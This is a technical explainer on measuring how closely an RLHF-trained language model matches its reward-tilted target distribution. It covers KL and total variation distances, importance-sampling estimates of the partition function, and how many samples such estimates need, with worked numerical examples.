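# Measuring how closely a trained language model matches a reward-tilted target distribution

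## What is a reward-tilted target, and what does it mean to match one?

A reward-tilted target is the probability distribution over texts that feedback training would ideally produce in a language model. Developers first train a model on a large body of text, then adjust it using a reward, a number that scores each output. The reward may come from a second model fitted to human judgements, or from a program that checks whether a mathematical answer is correct. Many methods for this second stage share the same target, which is the original model's distribution reweighted so that texts with a high reward become more likely.

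In practice, training usually doesn't reach the target exactly. The network may be unable to represent the target, or the optimisation may settle before reaching it. Average reward is a poor measure of the remaining gap, since a model can score highly and still be far from the target. Measuring the gap requires an exact definition of the target and a definition of distance between distributions.

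### A language model as a distribution over texts

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, times the probability that the text ends where it does. *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (2023) starts from the same product. If the three tokens of a short text have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4, and the ending has probability 0.5, the text has probability 0.02. These products add up to 1 over all possible texts, so a language model is a probability distribution over whole texts.

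Let x be a complete text. The base model, a, is the language model before feedback training, and a(x) is the probability it gives to x. The base model has often had some supervised training on example answers. The trained model, π, is the model after feedback training. The reward r(x) is defined only for complete texts, which causes much of the difficulty later on.

### The target

The target combines the base model and the reward by multiplication. Each text first receives an unnormalised score

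P(x) = a(x) exp(r(x)/β),

where β is a positive number, the penalty strength. These scores do not add up to 1. Their sum over all texts is the partition function, Z, and dividing by it gives the target distribution:

p(x) = P(x) / Z.

An increase in reward of β ln 2 doubles a text's weight relative to the others. When β is large the exponential factor stays near 1 and the target resembles the base model; when β is small the target leans heavily towards the best-rewarded texts. (Some papers use β for the inverse of this quantity, so that a large value means a strong tilt.)

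A small example makes this concrete. Suppose that a prompt has only four possible answers, and set β = 1.

| Answer | Base a | Reward r | exp(r/β) | Score P | Target p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.25 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.125 | 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.125 | 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The scores add up to Z = 2, and the target gives each answer a probability of one quarter. Answer A has the lowest reward but is as likely as the others because the base model gave it such a high probability.

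Answers C and D have the same reward, and the target keeps them in the same proportion as the base model does. In general, if two texts have equal reward, the exponential factors cancel and p(x)/p(x′) = a(x)/a(x′). *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) identifies this property as what distinguishes the ideal result of reinforcement learning from that of some rival methods. A stronger tilt does not change it. With β = 0.1, the target in the example would put almost all its probability on C and D, still split equally between them. Fidelity, in the sense of closeness to the target, therefore requires a model both to favour high-reward texts and to keep the base model's relative preferences among texts with equal reward.

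Language models mostly answer prompts, and each prompt has its own target. In *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting*, Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2021) define these targets using a separate score and partition function Z(c) for each prompt c. A single trained model has to approximate all the targets, so they judge it by its average divergence from them across prompts. Z(c) can differ enormously between prompts. With a pass/fail reward, it can be close to 1 on an easy question and tiny on a hard one.

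The reward's zero point is also arbitrary for each prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) shows that two reward functions have the same target if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Adding 1 to all four rewards in the example raises Z from 2 to about 5.4 and every model's mean reward by 1, but each answer's target probability stays at one quarter. Neither Z nor the level of the reward is therefore enough alone to show how closely a model matches the target.

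### Where such targets come from

The commonest origin is a penalty on drift. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train the model to raise its average reward and subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions q and s, KL(q‖s) is the average of log(q(x)/s(x)) over texts x drawn from q. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise; with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Writing E for an average over the trained model's own texts, the training objective is

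J(π) = E[r(x)] − β KL(π‖a),

which explains why β is the penalty strength. To find the best possible π, expand the divergence between π and the target:

KL(π‖p) = E[log π(x) − log a(x) − r(x)/β + log Z]

= KL(π‖a) − E[r(x)]/β + log Z

= log Z − J(π)/β.

Rearranged, this gives J(π) = β [log Z − KL(π‖p)]. Since Z does not depend on π, J is highest exactly when KL(π‖p) is zero, which means π = p. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) published this proof in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, and remarked that earlier work had mentioned the optimum only briefly and without a derivation. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that even when no available model can equal p, ranking models by J is the same as ranking them by their divergence from p. Anyone who has computed J therefore needs only an estimate of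 the constant log Z to calculate that divergence.

The derivation also applies to direct preference optimisation (Rafailov and colleagues), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without reinforcement learning but has the same optimum. It does not cover training without an explicit KL penalty, which many developers now leave out. Nicolicioiu and colleagues argue that the formula is still a reasonable model in that case, because training starts at the base model and rarely runs to convergence. This argument is weaker than a derivation, and the analyst has to choose a β because none was used in training. They also show that when a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen a correct answer, the ideal end point is a tilt by something other than the reward, so p would be the wrong distribution to compare the model with.

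Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the same formula as Bayesian inference in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Bayesian inference multiplies a prior distribution by the strength of the evidence for each possibility, then normalises the result into a posterior. Here the base model is the prior, exp(r(x)/β) is the evidence and the target is the posterior. This interpretation is literal if the reward is never positive and β = 1. For example, if r(x) is the log probability that x is inoffensive, then exp(r(x)) is that probability, Z is the probability that a random text from the base model is inoffensive, and p is the base model's distribution given that the text is inoffensive. The penalised objective is then a lower bound on log Z and falls short of it by KL(π‖p). Statisticians maximise bounds of this kind in variational inference, a standard technique for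 approximating a posterior.

This view is useful because it separates two possible failures. The target may not reflect what people want, for instance because the reward model is flawed, or the trained model may not match the target. Distance from p measures only the second failure, so a model could match p perfectly and still behave badly if the reward is wrong.

One objection to using p as the standard is that someone who wants the single best translation or summary has no use for a faithful distribution over many. Korbak, Perez and Buckley acknowledge this, but answer that users can measure the model's uncertainty from a full distribution, and that the single most probable output is often of poor quality. Those are reasons to care about the full distribution, but a large distance from p may not be a defect for a user who needs one correct answer and trusts the reward completely.

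A target can also come from a pass/fail filter. Let b(x) be 1 if the text x passes a test and 0 if it fails. The target is then a(x)b(x)/Z, the base model restricted to passing texts. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a ban on curse words. Texts with a curse get zero probability, and all others keep their relative probabilities. Z is now the pass rate, the share of the base model's texts that pass. Dymetman shows that among all distributions whose texts always pass, this one is closest to the base model. For a pass/fail reward, the tilted target approaches this distribution as β shrinks towards zero.

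The same analysis shows that two experiments with equal β may have very different targets, because the target also depends on how often the base model passes. For a target in which 90 per cent of texts pass, β must be about 0.23 if the base model passes 10 per cent of the time, and about 0.45 if it passes half the time. A base model that already passes 90 per cent of the time needs no tilt, which corresponds to an infinite β.

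Some requirements apply to a model's output as a whole, so no single text can meet or violate them. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, started with a version of the language model GPT-2 that wrote biographies, of which only about 7 per cent were about women, and wanted to raise that share to 50 per cent. Exactly one distribution meets this requirement while staying as close as possible to the base model, and it again has the tilted form. It multiplies the weight of every biography of a woman by the same factor, about 12.5 here, and leaves the weight of every other biography unchanged before normalisation. Women are the subject of exactly 50 per cent of biographies under this target, but the trained model reached only roughly 36 per cent.

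### What can and cannot be computed

We can compute the score P(x) for any single text by running the base model and the reward on it and multiplying the results. We can also compute the ratio p(x)/p(x′) for two texts, since Z cancels. The trained model is even easier to work with, because we can draw texts from it and compute π(x) for each.

Z is impractical to compute because it is a sum over every possible text, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^470 texts of exactly 100 tokens. Without Z, P(x) can be computed but the probability p(x) cannot. Knowing Z would still not provide a way to generate samples, because a language model generates text token by token and the target does not specify how to choose each token. The reward applies only once the text is complete.

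Filters are a partial exception, because one can sample exactly from the target by drawing texts from the base model and discarding those that fail. The lower the pass rate, the more draws this takes. Two of the filters that Khalifa and colleagues tested required the word "amazing" or the word "Wikileaks". About one GPT-2 text in 1,000 contained "amazing" and about one in 12,500 contained "Wikileaks", so each accepted text takes about 1,000 draws on average for the first filter and 12,500 for the second.

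### Measuring the distance

KL divergence is not symmetric, and the two directions pick up different faults.

Reverse KL, KL(π‖p), is the average of log(π(x)/p(x)) over the trained model's texts. It grows when the model often writes texts that are unlikely under the target. KL-penalised training reduces this direction, as the derivation above shows. Forward KL, KL(p‖π), is the average of log(p(x)/π(x)) over the target's texts. It grows when the target contains texts that the model now almost never writes.

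When the target comes from a strict filter, reverse KL is infinite for every neural language model, however good. The model gives every text a nonzero probability, including texts that fail the filter. The target gives those texts zero probability, so log(π(x)/p(x)) is infinite for them. Forward KL does not have this problem, because it averages only over texts that pass.

Total variation distance (TVD) is half the sum of |π(x) − p(x)| over all texts. It is symmetric and runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no text in common. For any set of texts, the probability under the model and the probability under the target differ by at most the TVD. However, TVD is insensitive to differences on rare texts. If a set of texts holds a thousandth of the target's probability, underweighting those texts adds at most 0.001 to the TVD, whether the model produces them rarely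 or almost never.

All these measures are zero exactly when the model equals the target. But Go and colleagues point out that if the network cannot represent the target, the model with the smallest reverse KL may be quite different from the model with the smallest forward KL.

A second mistake is to measure the right quantity between the wrong pair of distributions. The distance from the trained model to the base, KL(π‖a), is the penalty term in the objective. It measures how far training has moved the model, but not in which direction. The distance from the trained model to the target, KL(π‖p), measures how far the model still is from matching the target. The distance from the target to the base, KL(p‖a), depends only on the base model, the reward and β, so it is fixed before training starts. The names can be confusing because Khalifa and colleagues use "reverse KL" for KL(π‖a). In this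 report, reverse KL always means KL(π‖p).

A filter shows how the three fit together. The distance from a filtered target to the base is −log of the pass rate, which for the "amazing" filter comes to 6.9 nats. A perfect match would therefore sit 6.9 nats from the base model, and a reading of zero would mean that training had achieved nothing. For any distribution whose texts all pass, Khalifa and colleagues give an exact relation:

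KL(π‖a) = KL(π‖p) + KL(p‖a).

If such a distribution lay 10 nats from the base, the filter would make 6.9 of them unavoidable, and the other 3.1 would be surplus change. The relation fails for distributions that sometimes break the constraint, so it does not directly apply to a real network's output.

### Two trained models compared

In the four-answer example, the target gives each answer a probability of 0.25. Two hypothetical training runs produce two models. The concentrated model gives answers A to D probabilities of 0.01, 0.01, 0.97 and 0.01, and the close model gives them 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. With only four answers, we can calculate every quantity by hand.

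| | Mean reward | KL to base | Reverse KL to target | Forward KL to target | TVD to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.52 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Target | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Concentrated | 1.37 | 1.89 | 1.22 | 2.08 | 0.72 |
| Close | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The concentrated model easily has the best mean reward, at 1.37 out of a possible 1.39. But a model that matched the target perfectly would score 0.87, so the extra half point is a sign that the concentrated model has departed from the target. It writes C 97 times as often as D, although the target gives them equal probability because they have the same reward and are equally likely under the base model.

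The problem shows up in the penalised objective, which at β = 1 is mean reward minus KL to base. The objective is 0.69 for the target, 0.67 for the close model, 0.52 for the base and −0.53 for the concentrated model. Subtracting each value from log Z = 0.69 gives the reverse KL column, up to rounding, as the derivation requires.

The two KL directions also differ on the concentrated model. Reverse KL comes almost entirely from C, which the model writes far too often. Forward KL comes from A, B and D, each of which the target would produce a quarter of the time. If the model cut those three answers from 0.01 to 0.0001 each, reverse KL would rise only from 1.22 to 1.38, while forward KL would rise from 2.08 to 5.52. In this example reverse KL cannot exceed ln 4, about 1.39, whichever answers the model drops, but forward KL has no upper limit.

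The concentrated model is farther from the target than the base model by every measure in the table, although the base model has had no feedback training. Its reverse KL to the target is about seven times the base model's.

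## How is the distance to the target computed when Z is unknown?

In the four-answer example, we computed Z by adding four scores. A real language model can produce far too many texts for that, but we can rewrite the sum as an average and estimate the average from a sample. We then use the estimate of Z in the formulas for KL divergence and total variation distance. Some useful comparisons don't require Z.

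### Estimating Z by importance sampling

Take any distribution q that we can both sample from and score, and call it the proposal. Multiplying and dividing each term of the sum by q(x) gives

Z = Σ P(x) = Σ q(x) · P(x)/q(x) = E_q[P(x)/q(x)],

where E_q is an average over texts drawn from q. The ratio P(x)/q(x) is the importance weight of the text x. To estimate Z, draw n texts from q, compute the weight of each one and take the mean, Ẑ. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions, as long as q gives some probability to every text with a positive score. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the weights divided by √n, so the best proposals are those whose weights vary little.

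The simplest proposal is the base model. Since P(x) = a(x) exp(r(x)/β), dividing by a(x) leaves a weight of exp(r(x)/β). For a pass/fail filter, texts that pass have weight 1 and the rest have weight 0, so the estimate of Z is the fraction of base-model texts that pass. In the four-answer example, answers A to D have weights 1, 2, 4 and 4 and base-model probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, so the mean weight is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, which is Z. The mean squared weight is 5.5, so the variance is 5.5 − 4 = 1.5, and 100 samples give a standard error of √(1.5/100) ≈ 0.12, or 6 per cent of Z.

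The other natural proposal is the trained model, for which the weight is exp(r(x)/β) a(x)/π(x). If the trained model matched the target exactly, every weight would equal Z and a single sample would be enough. How well it works in practice depends on the model:

| Proposal | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Weight of D | Variance | Standard error, 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
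| Base | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1.5 | 0.12 |
| Close | 1.67 | 1.67 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Concentrated | 50 | 50 | 0.52 | 50 | 71 | 0.84 |

The close model is a better proposal than the base model. The concentrated model is much worse. Its mean weight is still 2, but 97 per cent of its samples have a weight of 0.52, and the estimate depends on how many of the rare answers with weight 50 turn up. (The next section deals with the number of samples this requires, and with estimates that look stable but are wrong.)

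The samples must come from the distribution whose probabilities go into the formula. Developers often generate text with top-p sampling, which drops the least likely tokens at each step, or with beam search, which looks for a text of high total probability. Neither method produces each text x with probability π(x). In their work on prompted models, Korbak and colleagues avoided this bias by using plain sampling whenever they estimated a divergence, although they used beam search when judging the quality of translations and summaries.

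### From Z to the three distances

Reverse KL is an average over the trained model's own texts, so it needs no reweighting:

KL(π‖p) = log Z + E_π[log(π(x)/P(x))].

The estimated distance is the average of log π(x) − log a(x) − r(x)/β over texts drawn from π, plus log Ẑ. For the close model, the quantity being averaged is −0.51 on A and B and −0.92 on C and D. Its average is −0.67, and adding log 2 = 0.69 gives 0.02, as in the earlier table.

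Forward KL is an average over the target's texts, which we usually cannot draw. Samples from a proposal can stand in for them if each one counts in proportion to its importance weight. In their 2022 work on distribution matching, Korbak and colleagues derive the formula

KL(p‖π) = −log Z + (1/Z) E_q[(P(x)/q(x)) log(P(x)/π(x))].

Suppose we use the base model as the proposal to measure the concentrated model. Then log(P/π) is 3.91 on A, B and D, and −0.66 on C. Multiplying by the weights and averaging over the base model gives 5.54. Dividing by Z gives 2.77, and subtracting log 2 leaves 2.08. The proposal can differ from both the target and the model being measured, so the same batch of base-model samples could be used to measure several trained models.

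Total variation distance also compares π(x) with p(x) = P(x)/Z, and Korbak and colleagues write it as an average over any proposal:

TVD = ½ E_q |π(x)/q(x) − P(x)/(Z q(x))|.

If the trained model is the proposal, the formula can be simplified further. The probability that the model has in excess on some texts must equal the probability that it lacks on others, so it is enough to add up the excess:

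TVD = E_π[max(0, 1 − P(x)/(Zπ(x)))].

Every term now lies between 0 and 1, so no single sample can dominate the average. For the close model, A and B each contribute 1 − 0.25/0.3 ≈ 0.17, while C and D contribute nothing. Since the model generates A or B 60 per cent of the time, the TVD is 0.10. An error in Z still affects the estimate because it changes the excess on every text.

Go and colleagues put these measures into one family, in which each is the average, under the target, of a function of the ratio t = π(x)/p(x). The function is −log t for forward KL, t log t for reverse KL and ½|1 − t| for TVD. The family also includes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and stays finite even when some of the model's texts have zero probability under the target. One set of weighted samples can therefore give estimates of all four. However, an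 average under the target leaves out texts with zero target probability, so the formula needs a separate term for them, which is infinite for reverse KL.

### Estimating the distance during training

Samples accumulate over a training run and can be used to refine the estimate of Z. Korbak and colleagues did this with an algorithm that trains a model to reduce forward KL to an explicit target. They also needed Z for the training itself, because subtracting a multiple of Z makes the updates less noisy.

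The algorithm keeps two models, the one in training and a proposal q that supplies the samples. Both start as the base model. At each iteration it

1. draws K texts from q and uses them to update the trained model;
2. averages the K importance weights P(x)/q(x) to get a new estimate of Z;
3. adds this estimate to a running mean over all iterations so far;
4. puts the running mean into the forward KL formula, once for the trained model and once for q;
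5. replaces q with the trained model if the trained model is closer to the target.

The running mean is unbiased because each batch gives an unbiased estimate, whichever proposal it came from. Korbak and colleagues add that the estimates improve during training, since the proposal moves towards the target. But the running mean weights early and late batches equally, so it can lose some of this improvement. In the four-answer example, the estimate from 100 base-model samples has a standard error of 0.12, and the estimate from 100 close-model samples has a standard error of 0.04. The plain average of the two has a standard error of 0.065, so it is less accurate than the second estimate alone. An average that gave noisier batches less weight would be more accurate.

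Step 5 does not depend on the accuracy of Z. The two forward KL estimates use the same samples and the same running mean, so the log Z terms cancel when we subtract one from the other, leaving a weighted average of log(q(x)/π(x)), divided by Z. Since Z is positive, an error in it can change the size of the difference but not its sign.

A running mean does not suit a model that answers prompts, because each prompt c has its own Z(c). In their work on prompted models, Korbak and colleagues estimate each Z(c) separately. They draw a batch of prompts, sample M answers to each one from the trained model, and average the M weights to get Ẑ(c). They then use the same M answers in the forward KL formula for that prompt and average the results over prompts. They also add a tiny constant to Ẑ(c) to prevent division by zero when no answer passes the filter. In training they used 32 answers per prompt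 for translation and summarisation and 64 for code, which is very few for a filter with a low pass rate (a later section discusses such small samples).

Another experiment compared training with a separate estimate of Z(c) for each prompt and with a single running constant shared by all prompts. On a translation task in which the model had to write numbers as digits, the model trained with separate estimates came much closer to its targets. The gap was smaller on tasks where Z(c) varied less from prompt to prompt.

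### Errors in log Z

The KL formulas contain log Z, and the logarithm of an unbiased estimate Ẑ is too low on average, because the logarithm falls more steeply below the true value than it rises above it. For example, if Z is 2 and Ẑ is equally likely to be 1 or 3, then Ẑ is unbiased, but the mean of log Ẑ is 0.55, while log Z is 0.69.

For large samples the shortfall is roughly the variance of the weights divided by 2nZ². With 100 samples from the base model it is only 0.002 in the four-answer example. With one sample it is exactly KL(q‖p), because

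E_q[log(P(x)/q(x))] = log Z − KL(q‖p).

For the base model that comes to 0.17. The same identity leads to the lower bounds on log Z in a later section.

An error in log Z enters the two KL formulas with opposite signs. If the estimate of log Z is 0.06 too low and everything else is exact, reverse KL comes out 0.06 too low and forward KL 0.06 too high. With 100 base-model samples, the estimate of Z is typically off by about 6 per cent, which shifts log Z by about 0.06. This error is small compared with the concentrated model's reverse KL of 1.22, but it is larger than the close model's reverse KL of 0.02, so the close model's estimate could easily come out negative.

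One way to reduce this error is to draw a single batch from the trained model and use it for both parts of the reverse KL formula. If w is the importance weight P(x)/π(x), the estimate becomes

log(mean of w) − mean of log w.

This estimate is never negative, and much of the sampling error cancels because a batch that happens to contain too many high-weight answers raises both terms by almost the same amount. For the close model, 100 samples give a standard error of about 0.0006, compared with more than 0.06 when log Z is estimated from a separate batch of 100 base-model samples.

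But the estimate is too low on average, sometimes by a lot. With one sample, it is zero for any model. The per-prompt estimate of forward KL has the same problem because it computes Ẑ(c) from the same samples it reweights. One sample again gives zero, and M samples give at most log M, which is 3.5 nats for 32 answers. The sign rule for errors in log Z therefore doesn't determine whether a forward KL estimate is too high or too low overall. A low Ẑ raises the −log Z term, but the reweighted average may be missing texts that would make the divergence large.

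For the filter that requires the word "WikiLeaks", Korbak and colleagues report that a model trained by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty passes 68 per cent of the time and has a forward KL of 0.00. That forward KL must be wrong. The filtered target puts all its probability on passing texts, while the model puts only 0.68 there, so forward KL must be at least −log 0.68 = 0.39. An overestimate of Z would produce a reading like this, and so would a batch with too few of the texts to which the model gives too little probability. The pass rate is easy to measure, so this check is easy to run for any filtered target.

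### Comparisons in which Z cancels

Two training runs can be compared by their reverse KL to the target without estimating Z, because log Z cancels when one is subtracted from the other. In the four-answer example, the average of log(π(x)/P(x)) is 0.53 for the concentrated model and −0.67 for the close one. The concentrated model is therefore 1.20 nats farther from the target, which agrees with the earlier table. For prompted models, log Z also cancels if both models answer the same prompts. Both runs must use the same base model, reward and β, because changing any of these changes the target. The difference doesn't show how far the better model is from the target.

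Adding the two KL directions also removes log Z, because it has a plus sign in one and a minus sign in the other:

KL(π‖p) + KL(p‖π) = E_π[log(π(x)/P(x))] + E_p[log(P(x)/π(x))].

For the concentrated model, the sum is about 3.3 nats. Unlike a difference between models, the sum is an absolute measure, and it is zero only for a perfect match. Neither KL direction can exceed it. But the second average requires real samples from the target. Rejection sampling can supply them when the reward has a known maximum, and a later section covers how much computation this takes. For a strict filter, target samples are easy to define, but the sum is infinite because reverse KL is infinite.

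A third method looks at individual texts. If the trained model matches the target, then π(x) = P(x)/Z, so log(P(x)/π(x)) equals log Z for every text. We can compute this quantity for any collection of texts, from any source, and see whether it is constant. In the example:

| Model | log(P/π) for A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Close | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
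| Concentrated | 3.91 | 3.91 | −0.66 | 3.91 |

Any variation in these values proves that the model doesn't match the target. A high value marks a text that the model writes too rarely compared with the others. The concentrated model's values for C and D differ by 4.6, the logarithm of the 97-to-1 preference it has developed between two equally good answers. Z cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt, and methods that learn from pairs of answers, such as direct preference optimisation, also use this fact.

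The variance of log(P/π) over the model's own texts also gives a rough estimate of the distance. When the model is near the target, its reverse KL is approximately half this variance. For the close model, this estimate is 0.0197, and the true value is 0.0201. The approximation is less accurate farther from the target. For the concentrated model, it gives 0.30, while the true value is 1.22.

log(P/π) can be constant across a sample even when the model does not match the target, because the sample may leave out texts where the two differ. For example, more than half of all batches of 20 answers from the concentrated model would contain only C, so log(P/π) would be constant within each of those batches. Including texts from other sources, such as the base model's answers or pairs chosen because they have the same reward, makes the check safer.

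### Reducing noise in the distance to the base

As derived earlier, reverse KL equals log Z + KL(π‖a) − E_π[r(x)]/β. KL(π‖a) compares the log-probabilities that the language models π and a give to the same texts, and developers estimate it constantly during training. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) compares several ways to estimate it.

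The plain Monte Carlo estimator averages log(π(x)/a(x)) over texts sampled from π. It is unbiased, but individual terms can be negative. The average of a small batch can therefore be negative too, even though the true divergence never is.

Many training libraries use a modified version that Amini and colleagues attribute to a 2020 proposal by John Schulman. It adds a(x)/π(x) − 1 to each term, which makes every term zero or positive. The added term averages zero over texts drawn from π, so in theory it introduces no bias. It is a control variate, a quantity with a known average that we add to an estimator to try to offset the estimator's fluctuations. A multiplier on the added term can adjust the strength of the correction, and the common version uses a multiplier of 1.

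The correction works well only when the two models are similar. In the four-answer example, it reduces the standard deviation of a single term from 0.41 to 0.05 for the close model, but raises it from 0.90 to 4.8 for the concentrated model. The increase occurs because a(x)/π(x) becomes very large on texts that are likely under the base model but very unlikely under the trained model. The ratio is 50 for answer A, and it may be far larger for some texts with a trained language model. Amini and colleagues note that the variance can be unbounded for some prompts.

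Another proposed estimator uses Rao–Blackwellisation, a standard statistical technique that replaces part of a random estimate with its exact average wherever we can calculate one. The log ratio for a text is a sum over its tokens. At each position, the plain estimator uses the log ratio of the one token the model sampled. The Rao–Blackwellised estimator instead averages the log ratios of all possible next tokens, weighted by the trained model's probabilities. This average is the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at that position. The estimate is the sum of these divergences along each text, averaged over the sampled texts. The only remaining randomness comes from the sampled text that precedes each position.

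Amini and colleagues prove that this estimator is unbiased and never negative, and that its variance is no greater than the plain estimator's. It does more arithmetic at each position, but the models have to compute probabilities for the whole vocabulary anyway, so the total computation is of the same order for both estimators.

The experiment to measure the gain took a GPT-2 model trained on film reviews and trained it further, with direct preference optimisation, to write positive ones. It then drew 4,000 continuations for each of 512 short prompts. The divergence between the original and further-trained models averaged 6.76 nats.

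| Estimator | Estimate, one sample per prompt | Estimate, ten samples per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Control variate, multiplier 1 | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| Control variate, best multiplier | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Rao–Blackwellised | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations. A fall from 0.16 to 0.11 cuts the variance roughly in half, which is the same gain in precision as taking about twice as many samples. The common control variate did much worse than no correction. It also gave the wrong average, which Amini and colleagues attribute to numerical instability in computing the ratio. Even with the best multiplier, it didn't visibly improve the estimate. The experiment covers one small model and one task, so the factor of two may not hold for others, although the new estimator is still guaranteed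 not to increase the variance.

The lower variance does not necessarily carry over to the estimated distance from the target. Rewards exist only for complete texts, so we can't average r(x) exactly over the next token. Near the target, log(π(x)/a(x)) and r(x)/β also rise and fall together, so their variations cancel within each text in the plain estimator. Replacing only the first term with a smoother estimate loses this cancellation.

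The four-answer example shows both effects. If each answer is a single token, the Rao–Blackwellised estimate of KL(π‖a) is exact and all remaining noise comes from the reward. For the concentrated model, which nearly always earns the same reward, the per-sample standard deviation of the whole log ratio falls from 0.78 to 0.15. For the close model, it rises from 0.20 to 0.58. The Rao–Blackwellised estimator is therefore better for measuring distance from the base, but the plain log ratio can be better for a model that has nearly reached its target.

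### A reward for which Z is known

With the base model as proposal, Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's answers. It therefore depends only on the distribution of those answers' rewards, and if we know that distribution, we can calculate Z exactly. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) build a training method on this observation in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*. They wanted to train on single answers with numerical rewards, where there is no second answer to cancel Z, and they could not feasibly estimate Z from samples. For normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of 1 and β = 0.1, they calculate that a usable estimate would take about e^100 (roughly 3 × 10^43) samples per prompt.

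Their solution is to change the reward. The quantile reward of an answer is the share of the base model's answers to the same prompt that score no higher. An answer that beats or equals 90 per cent of them has a quantile reward of 0.9. If the original reward varies continuously, the quantile rewards of the base model's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the original distribution looked like. The average of exp(r/β) is then a simple integral:

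Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β(exp(1/β) − 1).

For β = 0.1, Z is about 2,200, so log Z is 7.70 for every prompt and every base model. We can put this value into the reverse KL formula. The base model has an average quantile reward of 0.5 and no distance from itself, so its reverse KL to the quantile target is 7.70 − 0.5/0.1 = 2.70 nats. For a trained model, we need only its average quantile reward and its distance from the base.

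The formula is exact only for continuous rewards. In the four-answer example, the quantile rewards are 0.5 for A, 0.75 for B and 1 for both C and D. With β = 1, the true Z is 2.03, but the formula gives 1.72. When a reward takes only a few values, such as pass and fail, Matrenok and colleagues recommend calculating Z from how often each value occurs among the base model's answers.

Some noise also remains because the quantiles are estimated from a sample of the base model's answers. Matrenok and colleagues used between 1 and 20 sampled answers per prompt. With 10, the estimated quantile of an answer near the median has a standard deviation of 0.16, which becomes an error of 1.6 nats in the answer's log score after dividing by β = 0.1. Averaging over many prompts removes much of this error from a measured distance, but it would still affect a test of whether log(P/π) is constant on individual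 texts.

The larger drawback is that changing the reward changes the target. The quantile target depends on how an answer ranks among the base model's answers, but not on how much higher its reward is. Matrenok and colleagues describe this target as approximately the result of drawing 1/β + 1 answers from the base model and keeping the best, or 11 answers for β = 0.1. A model could match this target closely and still be far from the one defined by the original reward, so the exact value of Z is useful only if measuring closeness to the quantile target is enough.

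## How many samples does the estimate need, and how does it fail?

An importance-sampling estimate of Z is correct on average, but in practice we run it only once. If the proposal rarely generates the texts that the target favours, most runs give a value that is too low, and the samples may contain no sign of the error. The number of samples needed to avoid this grows exponentially with the distance from the target to the proposal.

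### Why the cost is exponential

Suppose log(p(x)/q(x)) is about 10 for nearly every text the target p produces. Those texts make up almost all of the target's output but only about one in e^10, or 22,000, of the proposal q's, so we would need about 22,000 draws from the proposal to expect one of them. The average of log(p(x)/q(x)) over the target's texts is the forward KL, KL(p‖q), so the rule of thumb is that the estimate needs about exp(KL(p‖q)) samples. This is about 150 samples for 5 nats, 22,000 for 10 nats and 500 million for 20 nats.

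A pass/fail filter is the simplest case. If the base model is the proposal, every passing text has the same ratio p(x)/a(x), which is 1 divided by the pass rate. So exp(KL(p‖a)) equals the average number of draws needed to get one accepted text.

*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proves a general result in terms of L = KL(p‖q) and s, a modest multiple of the typical spread of log(p(x)/q(x)) around L when x comes from the target. About exp(L + s) samples are enough, and about exp(L − s) are too few. With too few samples, the estimate is usually too low. With exp(L − t) samples, the probability that it reaches even half of Z is at most e^(−t/2), plus a term that is small if t is well above the spread. If L is 20 nats, 485,000 samples is about a thousandth of exp(L), and the first term is about 3 per cent. If the second term is also small, the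 estimate is almost certain to be less than half of Z.

The spread of the log ratios log(p(x)/π(x)) under the target can matter as much as their average, which is the forward KL. In the four-answer example, the forward KL from the target to the concentrated model is 2.08, which gives an estimate of only exp(2.08), or about 8 samples. The ratio p(x)/π(x) is 25 for A, B and D but 0.26 for C, so the log ratios have a standard deviation of 1.98 under the target. Adding one standard deviation to the KL raises the estimate to exp(2.08 + 1.98), or about 58 samples.

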